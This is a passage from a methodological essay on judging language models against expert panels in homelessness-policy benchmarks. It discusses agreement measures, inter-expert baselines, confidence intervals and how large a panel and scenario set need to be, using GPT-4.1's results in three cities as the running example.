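Embeddings are also bad at detecting opposition, which matters most when judges disagree. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences about research grants had a similarity of 0.96, which rose to 0.98 when one was negated. Embeddings might therefore treat "vouchers will raise rents" and "vouchers will not raise rents" as the same reason. *Sentence-BERT* (2019) reports that its program was worse at matching arguments on a topic missing from its training examples, with a drop of about 7 points of correlation.

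Researchers could find the right floor for their own benchmark by comparing justifications from models that chose different options in the same scenario. If those score about as high as justifications for the same option, the measure is mostly detecting the shared topic. A better method is to have people mark which reasons each text gives, from a list such as cost, speed, safety and independence, and calculate alpha on the marks. That takes longer, but it would show whether a model and an expert who both chose flats gave the same reasons.

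### Which measures to report

The main measure should depend on what the charity will do with the ranking. If it will fund one plan, the main measure should be top-choice agreement, reported with average overlap to give credit for near misses. Tau is better if the whole order matters, for example if the charity will work down the list until the money runs out. Alpha is best for ratings, and for panels where different experts answered different scenarios. Researchers should choose the measure before they see the results, because someone who calculates all five measures in the table above can usually find one that favours the model.

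Benchmark designers should still publish more than one measure of agreement. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement, kappa and alpha together, because the chance-corrected figures are hard to interpret when most answers are the same. A policy benchmark should report at least the raw top-choice rate, the chance rate used to correct it, how often each judge picked each type of policy, and tau, with a note that 1 means identical rankings. A charity that saw only the top choices in Johannesburg would think GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts as well as they agreed with each other. If it saw only tau, it would think the model did much worse. With both figures, it would know to be more careful about using the model to choose a second or third plan.

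## Why agreement between experts is the baseline

GPT-4.1 matched the Johannesburg experts' first choices 55% of the time. A charity can judge that figure better by comparing it with how often the experts match each other. It looks poor next to 100% and good next to 25%, the rate for random choice among four options, but neither comparison helps a charity much.

### A bar between chance and perfection

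A model can match every expert in every scenario only if the experts always agree. The two Johannesburg experts had different first choices in five of their ten scenarios. In those five, any answer must differ from at least one expert's choice, so no model could have scored 100%.

Chance is too easy a baseline, because a judge can beat it by ruling out a bad option or always picking a popular kind of policy, without weighing the serious options against each other.

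Agreement between experts usually lies between these extremes, and it shows how often advice would change if one expert replaced another. Suppose a charity in Johannesburg normally asks one of the two experts which policy to fund. Judged by first choices alone, the recommendation would change half the time if the charity asked the other expert instead, and 45% of the time if it asked GPT-4.1.

The comparison is fair because both figures give the agreement between two individual judges, calculated with the same measure on the same scenarios. Both figures rise when a scenario includes an option that everyone rejects and fall when two of its options are nearly identical.

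Evidence from other subjects suggests that models tend to agree with experts more on questions where the experts agree with each other. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts and models answer 21 questions about how supportively people had replied to someone with a personal problem. On a version of kappa that gives credit for near misses, the experts' agreement with each other ranged from 0.11 to 0.84, depending on the question. It was 0.76 on whether a reply explored the person's experiences, but 0.29 on whether it communicated understanding. Across the questions, the correlation between the experts' agreement with each other and the model's agreement with them was 0.67. For crowd workers, the correlation was only 0.17. A fixed pass mark of 0.6 would have failed the model on questions where the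 experts' own agreement was also below 0.6.

How much experts agree depends as much on the instructions as on the question. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-sorting tasks from 14 political science studies with three doctoral students and 13 models. On the seven tasks where the students agreed most, their average agreement (alpha) was 0.61, and every model except the oldest had an agreement with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. On the other seven, the students averaged 0.28 and the same models were between 0.29 and 0.44. When the researchers clarified the rules for one task, agreement between the students rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to the new figure. Anyone who rewrites the instructions for a policy benchmark therefore needs new expert rankings as well as new model answers.

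This baseline's weakness is that careless experts lower it. In the earlier example, two experts who each named a shared favourite 80% of the time agreed on 65% of scenarios, while a model that always named it matched them on 80%. If the experts were tired and named it 60% of the time, they would agree on 41% of scenarios and the model would match them on 60%. Its lead would grow from 15 points to 19, although its answers had not changed. Errors lower the baseline more than the model's score because either expert can make them.

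A benchmark can guard against this by setting a minimum level of agreement for the experts too. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026) did so in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, an evaluation for a company that sells access to scientific papers. They used a model to check whether answers to medical questions contained the required facts, and had three experts check a sample. The model's average kappa with an expert was 0.59, compared with 0.48 between two experts. But the experts' alpha was 0.53 on the simplest version of the question, below the minimum of 0.80 set in advance. Dorm and Vesterbacka therefore drew no conclusion about whether the model was good enough, and described its higher kappa as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

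### GPT-4.1 and the homelessness experts

The revised paper by Le Coz and colleagues has two experts in each of three cities, which makes the comparison possible.

| City | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and an expert | Same first choice: two experts | Tau: GPT-4.1 and an expert | Tau: two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
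| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Average | 52% | 40% | 0.27 | 0.30 |

On first choices, GPT-4.1 equals or beats the baseline in every city. On full rankings, it is ahead in Barcelona and South Bend but so far behind in Johannesburg that its average falls slightly below the experts'. With ten scenarios per city, some of these gaps could be due to chance.

Most of the model's lead on first choices comes from South Bend, where the baseline is too low to mean much. The two experts agreed only 20% of the time, while someone picking options at random would match an expert 25% of the time on average. The model's 50%, or ten matches in 20 comparisons, is more informative. The experts shared a favourite in only two scenarios, so a single answer could match at most one expert in each of the other eight. If GPT-4.1 gave one answer per scenario, it must have chosen at least one expert's favourite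 in eight or nine of the ten, compared with the four or five expected from random choice.

The choice of measure can reverse the result in other fields too. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) had models sort research papers into topics and compared the results with published surveys. On a measure that looks only at which papers end up in the same group, the models' agreement with the published survey was 36%, higher than the 23% agreement between two human annotators. On a measure that compares the whole chain of headings above each paper, the models' agreement with the survey was 28%, lower than the 51% between the annotators.

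The first version of the homelessness paper, from September 2025, had only one expert per city, so it had no local baseline for agreement between experts. GPT-4.1 matched the South Bend expert's first choice 60% of the time, but its tau with that expert was only 0.10. Le Coz and colleagues took the low tau as a sign that the model and the expert had different priorities. In the revised version, the tau between two South Bend experts was 0.17. The model and the expert therefore disagreed only slightly more than two experts did, so the low tau is little evidence of a problem specific to models.

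With only one expert, a benchmark can't show whether the model or the expert differs from most experts. One Johannesburg scenario in the first version concerned an open-air drug scene. The expert ranked a surge in policing first, while GPT-4.1 ranked it last and preferred a supervised site for drug use. Either ranking could have been unusual among experts in the city.

The first version did have a human baseline for the universal scenarios, which have no particular setting. The Johannesburg and South Bend experts shared a first choice in 40% of them. Le Coz and colleagues called GPT-4.1's 60% agreement with the South Bend expert notable because it exceeded that baseline. But the model matched the Johannesburg expert only 20% of the time, so its average across the two experts was also 40%. Its average tau was 0.23, higher than the experts' 0.07. Averaging over the whole panel stops researchers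 from singling out the expert who agrees most with the model.

The revised version compares three of its six experts, one from each city, on the universal scenarios. Their agreement was 33% on first choices, with a tau of 0.07. These figures are a poor baseline for advice about a real city, because each expert may have pictured their own city.

### Why a model can beat the baseline

Simple arithmetic shows that, on policy dilemmas, a model with no special insight can score higher than the level of agreement between humans. People often assume that this level is the highest score a model could earn, but *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of agreement measures, says that model-based evaluation has undermined this assumption.

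Suppose that in one scenario 50% of experts would choose permanent flats, 30% rent vouchers, 10% container homes and 10% a land trust. If p_k is the share of experts who choose option k, two experts picked at random agree at this rate:

expert-expert agreement = sum of p_k² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.36

A model that gives the most common answer matches a random expert more often:

model-expert agreement = largest p_k = 0.50

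A model can match half of all experts just by giving the most popular answer, flats. An expert who prefers flats also matches half, but one who prefers vouchers matches 30%, and one who prefers containers or the land trust matches 10%, so the experts' average, which is the baseline, is 36%. Giving the most popular answer never scores below the baseline, and it scores the same only if all the options that experts choose are equally popular.

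The most popular answer might still be a bad one. On tasks with a right answer, a model can beat the baseline by making fewer mistakes than people do. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) therefore separates accuracy, meaning agreement with a true answer that nobody can observe, from agreement with people's pooled answers. A dilemma with several defensible options may have no true answer, so a lead over the baseline is evidence that the model's choices are typical rather than better.

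The highest possible score depends on the panel. With two experts, a model can match both of them when they agree but only one when they differ. If A is the share of scenarios in which they agree, the ceiling is:

highest average agreement = A + (1 − A) ÷ 2 = (1 + A) ÷ 2

That gives a maximum of 75% in Barcelona and Johannesburg and 60% in South Bend. GPT-4.1's 50% in South Bend is therefore closer to the maximum than its 55% in Johannesburg. For the three experts compared on the universal scenarios, the maximum is between 57% and 67%, depending on how often all three agreed.

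A model could reach the two-expert ceiling by copying one of the experts. In South Bend, it would match that expert every time and the other expert 20% of the time, for an average of 60%. It would beat the baseline by 40 points while giving the same advice as a person on the panel. The advantage arises because the model's score includes its agreement with the expert it copied, while the baseline never compares an expert with themselves. A third expert with the same general outlook would not have this advantage and should score about 20%.

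Small panels also make the ceiling look higher than it is. In the example with flats and vouchers, two experts agree 36% of the time, so the formula gives a ceiling of 68%, but no fixed answer can match more than 50% of the wider profession. A model can gain the extra 18 points only if its answers happen to fit those two experts. Benchmark designers who want to describe experts in general should therefore report the two-expert ceiling as a limit for that panel and recruit more experts to estimate the limit for the profession.

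### When the model faces a consensus

Many studies measure a model's agreement with an expert consensus, such as the panel's average rating or majority vote, and compare it with the agreement between two individual experts. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a consensus is easier to agree with than an individual expert.

In the example with four housing options, a large panel's majority choice would be flats. A model that chose flats would match the consensus 100% of the time, while two experts would match each other 36% of the time. This 64-point gap is almost no evidence of how good the model's judgement is. A single expert would match the consensus half the time, and the model would match a single expert half the time.

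In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) asked 16 practising managers to rate AI-written answers to ten business problems on four qualities, from 1 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same answers, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' average. The average correlation between pairs of managers was 0.158. Ozturk Birim and colleagues concluded that the model agrees with the experts' overall opinion more consistently than one expert agrees with another.

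Averaging 16 people's ratings removes much of their individual variation, so the average is easier to match than any one manager. If every pair of raters has the same correlation r, one rater's correlation with the average of m others is approximately:

r × √m ÷ √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

With r at 0.158 and m at 15, the result is about 0.34, which is the figure to compare with 0.715. By the same reasoning, the model's correlation with a typical individual manager is about 0.33, which is the figure to compare with 0.158. In both comparisons, the model's correlation is about twice the managers', rather than more than four times as high.

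Claude's lead has other explanations besides good judgement. The managers' ratings averaged 4.58 out of 5, which left little variation for any two of them to agree on. Claude was also much harsher, averaging 3.53, but the correlation does not reflect that difference. Its ratings came within one point of the managers' average in only 57.5% of cases.

Comparing a model with a consensus can also exaggerate its lead on simple choices. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people and a model judged which of two arguments was more persuasive. The model agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56% of the time. But on average, 65% of people sided with the majority, so the model's lead falls from 16 points to 7 when both are compared with the majority. The 65% is slightly inflated because each person's vote helped to make the majority.

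*Jawboning the Fed* (2026), a study of political pressure on the US central bank, compares people with models both as groups and as individuals, so readers can compare like with like. When people and models classified a set of articles, the people's majority verdict matched the models' 81% of the time. Two people agreed only 67 to 68% of the time, and one person and one model agreed about as often.

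Using a median as the reference can cause trouble too. Kumar and colleagues compared their model with the median of three experts' ratings and got a median kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.58 between pairs of experts. Pooling three people's ratings removes less individual variation than pooling 16, but even a small advantage to the model from pooling could explain a lead of 0.02.

### Leaving one expert out

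Researchers who want to keep a consensus reference can make the comparison fair by testing each expert in the same way as the model:

1. Remove one expert from the panel.
2. Pool the remaining experts' answers, for example by averaging the ranks they gave each option.
3. Compare the removed expert with this pooled answer.
4. Compare the model with the same pooled answer.
5. Repeat for every expert and average the two sets of results.

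The removed expert is scored against an answer based only on the other experts' responses, and the model is scored against the same answer. If researchers score first choices, they also need a rule for ties, since four experts may split two against two.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, show that a model's apparent lead over human raters can depend on how agreement is measured. Nine computer science students had rated how easy 124 pieces of program code were to read. The model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the students' median rating, slightly above the 0.23 among the students. But when He and colleagues compared each student with the median of the other eight, the students' figure rose to 0.40. The model was also behind, at 0.11 against 0.18, when both it and the students were compared with individual students. Both comparisons removed the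 model's apparent lead, but neither gap was statistically significant, so the data do not prove that the model is worse.

Newer models did no better on this task. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19 against the students' median. He and colleagues made nine comparisons on three programming tasks, and overall the original models fell below the fair human baseline. The gap was similar whether they compared individuals with individuals or pooled ratings with pooled ratings. For a policy benchmark, comparing individuals is the better default because it is easier to explain and needs no rule for combining rankings.

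The leave-one-out method makes little difference with very small panels. With two experts, removing one leaves a "consensus" of one, so the method is the same as comparing individuals. He and colleagues recommend at least four raters. In the homelessness benchmark, only the universal scenarios have enough rankings, because all six experts ranked them, although the published comparison uses only three experts.

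Even a fair human baseline gives misleading results if researchers look only at the scenarios on which experts disagreed. In one of the programming tasks, three people rated each summary of code. On summaries where all three gave different ratings for content, GPT-4-turbo had an alpha of 0.41 to 0.45 with the median, while agreement among the people was near zero, so the model appears to do much better than the people.

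He and colleagues then put a person in the model's place. They set aside one rater and used disagreement between the other two to decide which summaries were contested. This third rater also seemed to beat the other two, by 0.48 for summaries of Java code and 0.39 for Python. Scored the same way, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30. The lead came from how the summaries were selected, because choosing cases on which two people disagree guarantees that their agreement will look low compared with anyone else's.

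The same thing happens when a reader singles out South Bend because GPT-4.1's lead is largest there. Most of that lead comes from the experts' unusually low agreement, which might well be higher on another ten scenarios. To study contested scenarios fairly, researchers should have one group of experts identify them and use a separate group to measure the baseline.

Some benchmarks combine everything into one number, with chance at 0 and expert-expert agreement at 1. For first choices, a simple version would be:

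rescaled score = (model-expert agreement − chance) ÷ (expert-expert agreement − chance)

GPT-4.1 would score 1.0 in Barcelona and 1.2 in Johannesburg. In South Bend the formula gives −5, because the experts agreed less often than they would by chance. He and colleagues propose a more careful version that gives less weight to cases on which people barely agree. In one task, the contested cases were half of the total but had 17% of the weight. A benchmark with two experts per scenario can't estimate such weights well, so it should publish the two rates separately.

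### Three other references

Experts can discuss a scenario and settle on one ranking instead of having their individual answers pooled. In a discussion, someone who missed a line in the scenario can correct the mistake, and someone who knows that a landowner will not sell can tell the others. This also resembles how a charity's board makes decisions. But one persuasive expert can sway the group, and the agreed ranking does not show any remaining dissent.

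Scoring models against answers that experts have agreed on makes it harder to compare the models with the experts. In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, the study of students' difficulties in mathematics, two people had a kappa of about 0.59 before they resolved their differences, and the best model scored 0.60 against the agreed answers. The people's first answers would probably match the agreed ones much more closely than they matched each other, so the similar scores don't show that the model did as well as the people. If two people agree on 60% of cases and always settle the rest by adopting one person's answer, their first answers will match the final ones 80% of the time on average. A fairer test needs a second panel that discusses the same cases separately. The agreement between the two panels' final rankings would be the baseline for the model. That doubles the number of experts, which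 may be worthwhile for a few important scenarios.

Another candidate is self-consistency, the rate at which an expert gives the same answer twice. A model can match an expert more often than that, although the measure is appealing because asking a model to do so seems unreasonable. In the example of the shared favourite, each expert would repeat their own choice only 65% of the time, less often than the model would match it.

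Self-consistency is also the wrong standard for someone who might replace that expert. If an expert repeats 90% of their choices but shares only half of them with a colleague, a model that matches half of them falls far short of the expert's self-consistency but agrees with the expert as often as the colleague does. Nobody would conclude from the same shortfall that the colleague was incompetent. Repeated rankings still help show whether a low baseline, such as South Bend's 20%, reflects lasting differences between the experts or careless answers.

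The most ambitious alternative is to match the whole distribution of expert answers. A simple measure of the mismatch is:

distance = half the sum of |model's share − experts' share| over all options

The distance is 0 if the model chooses each option as often as experts do, and 1 if it chooses only options that no expert chooses. In the earlier example, a model that always chose flats would have a distance of 0.50. A model that chose flats in 50% of its runs, vouchers in 30% and each of the others in 10% would have a distance of 0.

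Top-choice agreement reverses the ranking of these two models. The first matches a randomly chosen expert 50% of the time and the second 36%, the same rate at which experts match one another. The better measure depends on how the model will be used. Top-choice agreement suits a charity that wants one recommendation, because the charity has little use for a model that gives the land trust as its answer one time in ten. But it would penalise a model for giving minority answers, which a foundation needs if it wants to know what experts would disagree about.

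The second model still has a drawback. An expert who prefers vouchers may have a settled view and good reasons for it, while the model may be choosing at random. Two charities with the same problem could then get different advice, even though nothing in their circumstances justifies it. The model would be more useful if it described the main positions and estimated how many experts hold each. Gong and colleagues found that direct estimates of this kind predicted public opinion better than role-play did.

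Matching a distribution also takes far more than two or three experts. If half the profession supports an option, support in a sample of ten experts will be at most 30% or at least 70% about a third of the time. Most policy benchmarks will not have the dozens of experts per scenario needed to estimate support much more accurately.

A less demanding test is whether models' answers vary most on the cases that divide people. Nakamura and colleagues measured how much their 13 models disagreed about each text, from 0 for a unanimous verdict to 0.5 for an even split. On the tasks where the students agreed most, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 when the three students were unanimous and 0.250 when they were split. The other tasks showed nearly the same pattern. A homelessness benchmark could run the same check with a handful of experts per scenario. If GPT-4.1 gave the same answer every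 time in scenarios that split the panel, a charity would know that the model's consistency didn't mean the question was settled.

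## How many scenarios and experts are needed

GPT-4.1's 30-point lead over the expert baseline in South Bend comes from only ten scenarios. A 95% confidence interval shows how much such figures can vary between sets of scenarios. If the sampling were repeated many times, 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate, which here is the rate the judges would reach over every scenario that the same process could have produced.

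The experts' two matches in ten scenarios give an interval of about 6 to 51%. The model's 50%, treated as five matches in ten, gives about 24 to 76%. Le Coz and colleagues report no intervals for these figures, which is normal in the field. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count of more than 400 benchmark papers, of which only 16% reported any statistics.

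### Intervals for small benchmarks

Both intervals use the Wilson score formula. The more familiar textbook method adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, where a standard error is the typical sampling error of an average. For two matches in ten, it gives −5% to 45%, although a match rate can't be negative. For no matches in ten, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certain.

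Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested such methods on simulated benchmarks with known true scores. The textbook intervals were too narrow on small benchmarks, and even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. Intervals from the bootstrap, which redraws the data at random many times, were also too narrow. Wilson score intervals did well, as did Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with an initial assumption about which scores are likely.

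The model's lead should be tested by calculating the difference between the two scores on each scenario, then the average and standard error of those differences, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Anything that affects both scores equally then cancels out. This matters because both rates depend on the same ten scenarios and the same two experts. A scenario with one obviously good option raises both rates, and an expert with unusual views lowers both. Comparing the two rates' intervals, even good ones, would treat the rates as if they came from separate samples.

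### South Bend, scenario by scenario

With two experts, each scenario can have one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Model-expert agreement | Expert-expert agreement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three choose the same option | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The model matches one expert | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Only the two experts match | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| All three choose different options | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Le Coz and colleagues publish only the averages, but if GPT-4.1 gave one answer per scenario, its ten matches in 20 comparisons for South Bend can be split in only two ways. The two experts agreed with each other in two of the ten scenarios. In the other eight, the model could match at most one expert each time, which gives at most eight matches. It must therefore have matched both experts in at least one of the two scenarios where they agreed. If it did so in one, it made two matches there and eight elsewhere.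 If it did so in both, it made four there and six elsewhere.

| | All three match | Model matches one expert | Only the experts match | All differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First possibility | 2 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Second possibility | 1 | 8 | 1 | 0 |

The average difference is 30 points in both cases. Only the scenarios where exactly one pair of judges matches help test whether chance could explain it, since the difference is zero in all the others. Three judges form three pairs, and GPT-4.1 belongs to two of them, so if it is just another expert, it should be in the matching pair two times in three.

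The model was in the matching pair in six scenarios out of six, or in eight out of nine. The probability of doing at least that well by chance is (2/3)⁶, or 0.09, in the first case and 0.14 in the second. Researchers usually want this probability, called the p-value, to be below 0.05 before they rule out chance. The 30-point gap could therefore be due to chance, though the model may have a real lead that ten scenarios are too few to confirm.

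A standard paired interval can lead to the opposite conclusion. For the first possibility, it runs from 12 to 48 points, which seems to rule out a lead of zero. But none of the ten differences is −1, so the formula does not account for the worst outcome for the model. The second possibility includes a single −1, and its wider interval runs from −5 to 65 points.

Bowyer and colleagues found the same weakness in simulated paired comparisons, where only the Bayesian intervals were reliable on small benchmarks. Arawjo instead recommends the Bonett–Price interval, which did better in the worst cases when each model's answer was scored as either right or wrong. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items, so it would not analyse any of the three cities separately.

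The combined results for all three cities are also inconclusive, since the published averages are consistent with p-values from 0.06 to 0.21. In Barcelona, where the model had no lead, it was in the matching pair exactly two-thirds of the time in every reconstruction with an informative scenario.

### Experts are a sample too

The South Bend calculation treats each scenario as an independent chance for any pair to match. But if GPT-4.1 and one expert both favour permanent housing while the other expert favours shelters, the first two will keep matching. With 1,000 scenarios the p-value would be tiny, yet it would show only that two of the three judges think alike, which could easily happen with three human experts too.

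A stricter test treats each judge's full set of rankings as a single unit. If the model is just another expert, it is as likely as anyone else to have the highest average agreement with the other judges. With two experts, that chance is one in three, however many scenarios they rank. It takes 19 experts to bring it down to one in 20, the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the claim is about experts in general, adding scenarios therefore can't make up for having only two experts. A charity that always consults the same two people can ignore this problem because it only needs to know how the model compares with them.

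Both kinds of sampling error appear in a formula that Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, applies to AI models that grade other models. A simplified version for a panel of experts is:

squared standard error = scenario variance ÷ scenarios + expert variance ÷ experts + joint variance ÷ (scenarios × experts)

The joint variance arises because experts differ in how they react to particular scenarios. Adding scenarios shrinks the scenario and joint terms but not the expert term. In Messing's simulations, intervals that did not account for the choice of judge and prompt contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed without becoming more accurate. On one safety benchmark with three AI judges, the choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score.

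The universal scenarios give a very rough estimate of the expert variance in homelessness policy. GPT-4.1 matched the three experts 20%, 40% and 60% of the time, a standard deviation of 20 points. With ten scenarios per expert, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 15 points even if the model's true match rate was the same for every expert. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of about 13 points for real differences between experts. With two experts, the model's average match rate would then be uncertain by 18 points either way, even with unlimited scenarios. Reducing that to 10 points would take seven experts.

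With a larger panel, researchers can estimate both errors by resampling. They randomly draw as many scenarios as they started with, allowing repeats, and do the same for experts. They then recalculate the model's lead and repeat the process thousands of times. The middle 95% of the leads forms the interval. Researchers must keep each expert's rankings together when resampling, so that the interval reflects views the expert holds across scenarios.

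Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, show what happens when researchers skip that last step. They used 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people had all rated for safety to test whether a simulated model with 30% of its answers scrambled did worse than an unscrambled one. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy was 0.019 when they drew new raters for each conversation and 0.045 when they kept the same raters throughout. For a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated all 20 comments in a batch, accounting for the batches raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500.

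This kind of resampling fails with two or three experts. With two, half of the draws select the same person twice. Comparing that person with themselves gives perfect agreement, which inflates the baseline. Discarding those draws leaves only the original pair, so the panel is the same in every remaining draw. With three experts, only two draws in nine include everyone. Resampling also cannot add a point of view that nobody on the panel holds.

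Researchers with a small panel can instead report each expert's result and check whether the overall finding holds when they remove any one expert. *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (2026) does this with four raters. All four preferred the AI's consultations, and its average lead stayed between 1.10 and 1.60 rating points whichever rater was left out. The result therefore does not depend on any single rater, although a fifth could still disagree. This check would not work in South Bend, where removing one of the two experts would leave no inter-expert baseline.

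### A rough sample size

Considering only scenarios for now, the number required depends on how much the difference varies between them:

scenarios = (1.96 × standard deviation ÷ margin)²

Suppose a benchmark compares a model's average agreement with two experts to the experts' agreement with each other. The model matches exactly one expert in 50% of scenarios, the experts match only each other in 25%, and the difference in agreement is zero in the rest. The average difference is then zero, and the standard deviation across scenarios is about 0.6. Estimating the average difference to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes (1.96 × 0.6 ÷ 0.10)², or about 140 scenarios.

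A study of that size would still miss a real 10-point lead about half the time, because its estimate is about as likely to fall below the true lead as above it. To give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of the chosen size, Miller's sample-size formula adds 0.84 to the 1.96. This doubles the required sample size to about 280.

| Scenarios | Margin of error | Lead detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
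| 10 | 37 points | 53 points |
| 40 | 19 points | 27 points |
| 140 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 280 | 7 points | 10 points |

If both South Bend experts had ranked all 40 of their city's scenarios, a true lead of 30 points would probably have been detectable, at least as a claim about those two experts. The formula is approximate and is least accurate for the smallest number in the table.

Related scenarios raise the requirement. A common approximation multiplies the number of scenarios by:

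1 + (scenarios per group − 1) × correlation within a group

If the scenarios fall into groups of five that share a trade-off, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8 and the benchmark needs about 250 scenarios instead of 140. On three established benchmarks, Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions made the standard error 1.1 to 3 times as large. The number of questions needed for a given precision rises with the square of the standard error, so a threefold increase means nine times as many questions.

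When scenarios are related, researchers should resample whole groups of them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does this with reworded versions of the same question. But Bowyer and colleagues found that Miller's correction for grouped questions still gave unreliable intervals on small benchmarks, and only a Bayesian method designed for such questions gave reliable ones at every size. A benchmark of forty scenarios about Barcelona that cover eight trade-offs would be small by this standard.

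Repeated runs of the model cost little, but they can't replace new scenarios. In one of Miller's examples, which uses right-or-wrong questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the score by a third, and asking it four times cuts it by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two-thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

### More experts or more scenarios

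Most research on whether to add experts or scenarios concerns short texts that anyone can rate. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) ran simulations based on five sets of human ratings to find the fewest ratings needed to tell a good model from a slightly corrupted copy. For comments that people had rated as toxic or not, comparing majority votes took 2,500 ratings, one per comment. Comparing the full spread of ratings took 1,000, with 120 people rating each of about eight comments.

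Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend in *Building better AI benchmarks* adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to capture the range of opinion. They consider the usual three to five raters too few for many purposes and often recommend more than ten. An earlier study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also supports collecting more ratings per item. In 16 of its 21 combinations of dataset and measure, the smallest successful budget used 25 to 100 ratings per item.

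Policy benchmarks can't simply copy these numbers. If each expert ranks 20 scenarios, 1,000 rankings require 50 experts. The 2025 simulations also treated the ratings of different items as independent, an assumption that the 2026 study by Pandita, Welty and colleagues showed to be too optimistic. Using one expert per scenario, the best choice for majority votes, makes it impossible to measure agreement between experts.

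The best number for measuring a model's lead over the baseline lies in between. The earlier example shows why. In it, 50% of experts choose flats, 30% vouchers and 10% each of the other options. If every scenario divides experts this way and the model answers like one of them, a margin of 10 points requires roughly the following numbers.

| Experts per scenario | Scenarios | Total rankings |
|---|---|---|
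| 2 | 119 | 238 |
| 3 | 59 | 177 |
| 4 | 41 | 164 |
| 6 | 27 | 162 |
| 10 | 19 | 190 |

Moving from two experts to four reduces the number of rankings needed by almost a third, because four experts form six pairs instead of one, which makes the baseline much steadier. Beyond six experts, each new expert's rankings mostly repeat what the panel has already provided about a scenario, so adding scenarios is more useful. The smaller scenario counts are risky because the formula is less accurate for them and a few unusual dilemmas could dominate the result.

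These figures don't account for experts' lasting views, which are a reason to recruit more experts than are needed to rank each scenario. A sensible plan for one city would be 40 scenarios and eight experts, each ranking 20 scenarios, so that every scenario gets four rankings. The group of experts who rank the same scenario should vary from one scenario to the next. The plan needs 160 rankings, compared with the 120 that Le Coz and colleagues collected across three cities. If the lead varies between experts as much as GPT-4.1's agreement seemed to on the universal scenarios, the margin of error would be about 13 points, before allowing for related scenarios.

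A panel whose answers researchers will pool into a consensus needs a separate calculation. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests how creatively models draw, uses this formula:

raters = 3 × (1 − r) ÷ r

Here r is the correlation between two individual raters, and the result is the number of raters each of two panels would need for their average ratings to have a correlation of 0.75. For creativity ratings in an earlier collection of drawings, r was 0.39, so each panel would need five raters. For managers who rated AI-written business advice, the average correlation was 0.158, so each panel would need 16 raters, which is the number who took part.

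### Several cities and models at once

South Bend's lead is the largest of three, and the largest is more likely to be inflated by chance, so its p-value needs correcting. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. With three cities, South Bend's p-value rises from 0.09 to 0.26, or from 0.14 to 0.43.

The chance of a false positive rises quickly with the number of tests. A benchmark that compared six models with experts in three cities on two measures would run 36 tests. If every model were equivalent to an expert and the tests were independent, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 in 84% of such studies. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies its correction for multiple comparisons to every pair of models, so users can't test only the few comparisons that look promising.

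Simple corrections for multiple comparisons can be too strict, because tests that use the same scenarios and experts tend to have correlated results. For benchmarks with at least 30 items, Arawjo recommends the Romano–Wolf method, which estimates this correlation from the data. Researchers can avoid much of the problem by naming one main comparison in advance, such as the average lead on first choices across all cities, and treating the rest as exploratory.

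Rankings also become less reliable as the number of models grows. Jha estimated a 28% probability that replacing experts with crowd workers would change at least one model's place in a ranking of six models, and an 86% probability with ten. The probability rises because more models in the same range of scores leave smaller gaps between neighbours. Two models less than about 4.3 points apart had at least a 5% chance of swapping places. That estimate came from thousands of comparisons, so a policy benchmark with ten scenarios would need much wider gaps to rank models as reliably.

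## Tests of whether a model can stand in for an expert

GPT-4.1's lead over the South Bend experts could be due to chance, but that doesn't mean the model is equivalent to an expert. With ten scenarios, the margin of error is about 37 percentage points, so almost any model would be "not significantly different" from the experts. In Barcelona, the experts matched each other 50% of the time, while someone picking options at random would match an expert 25% of the time on average, and even that gap would usually be too small to detect.

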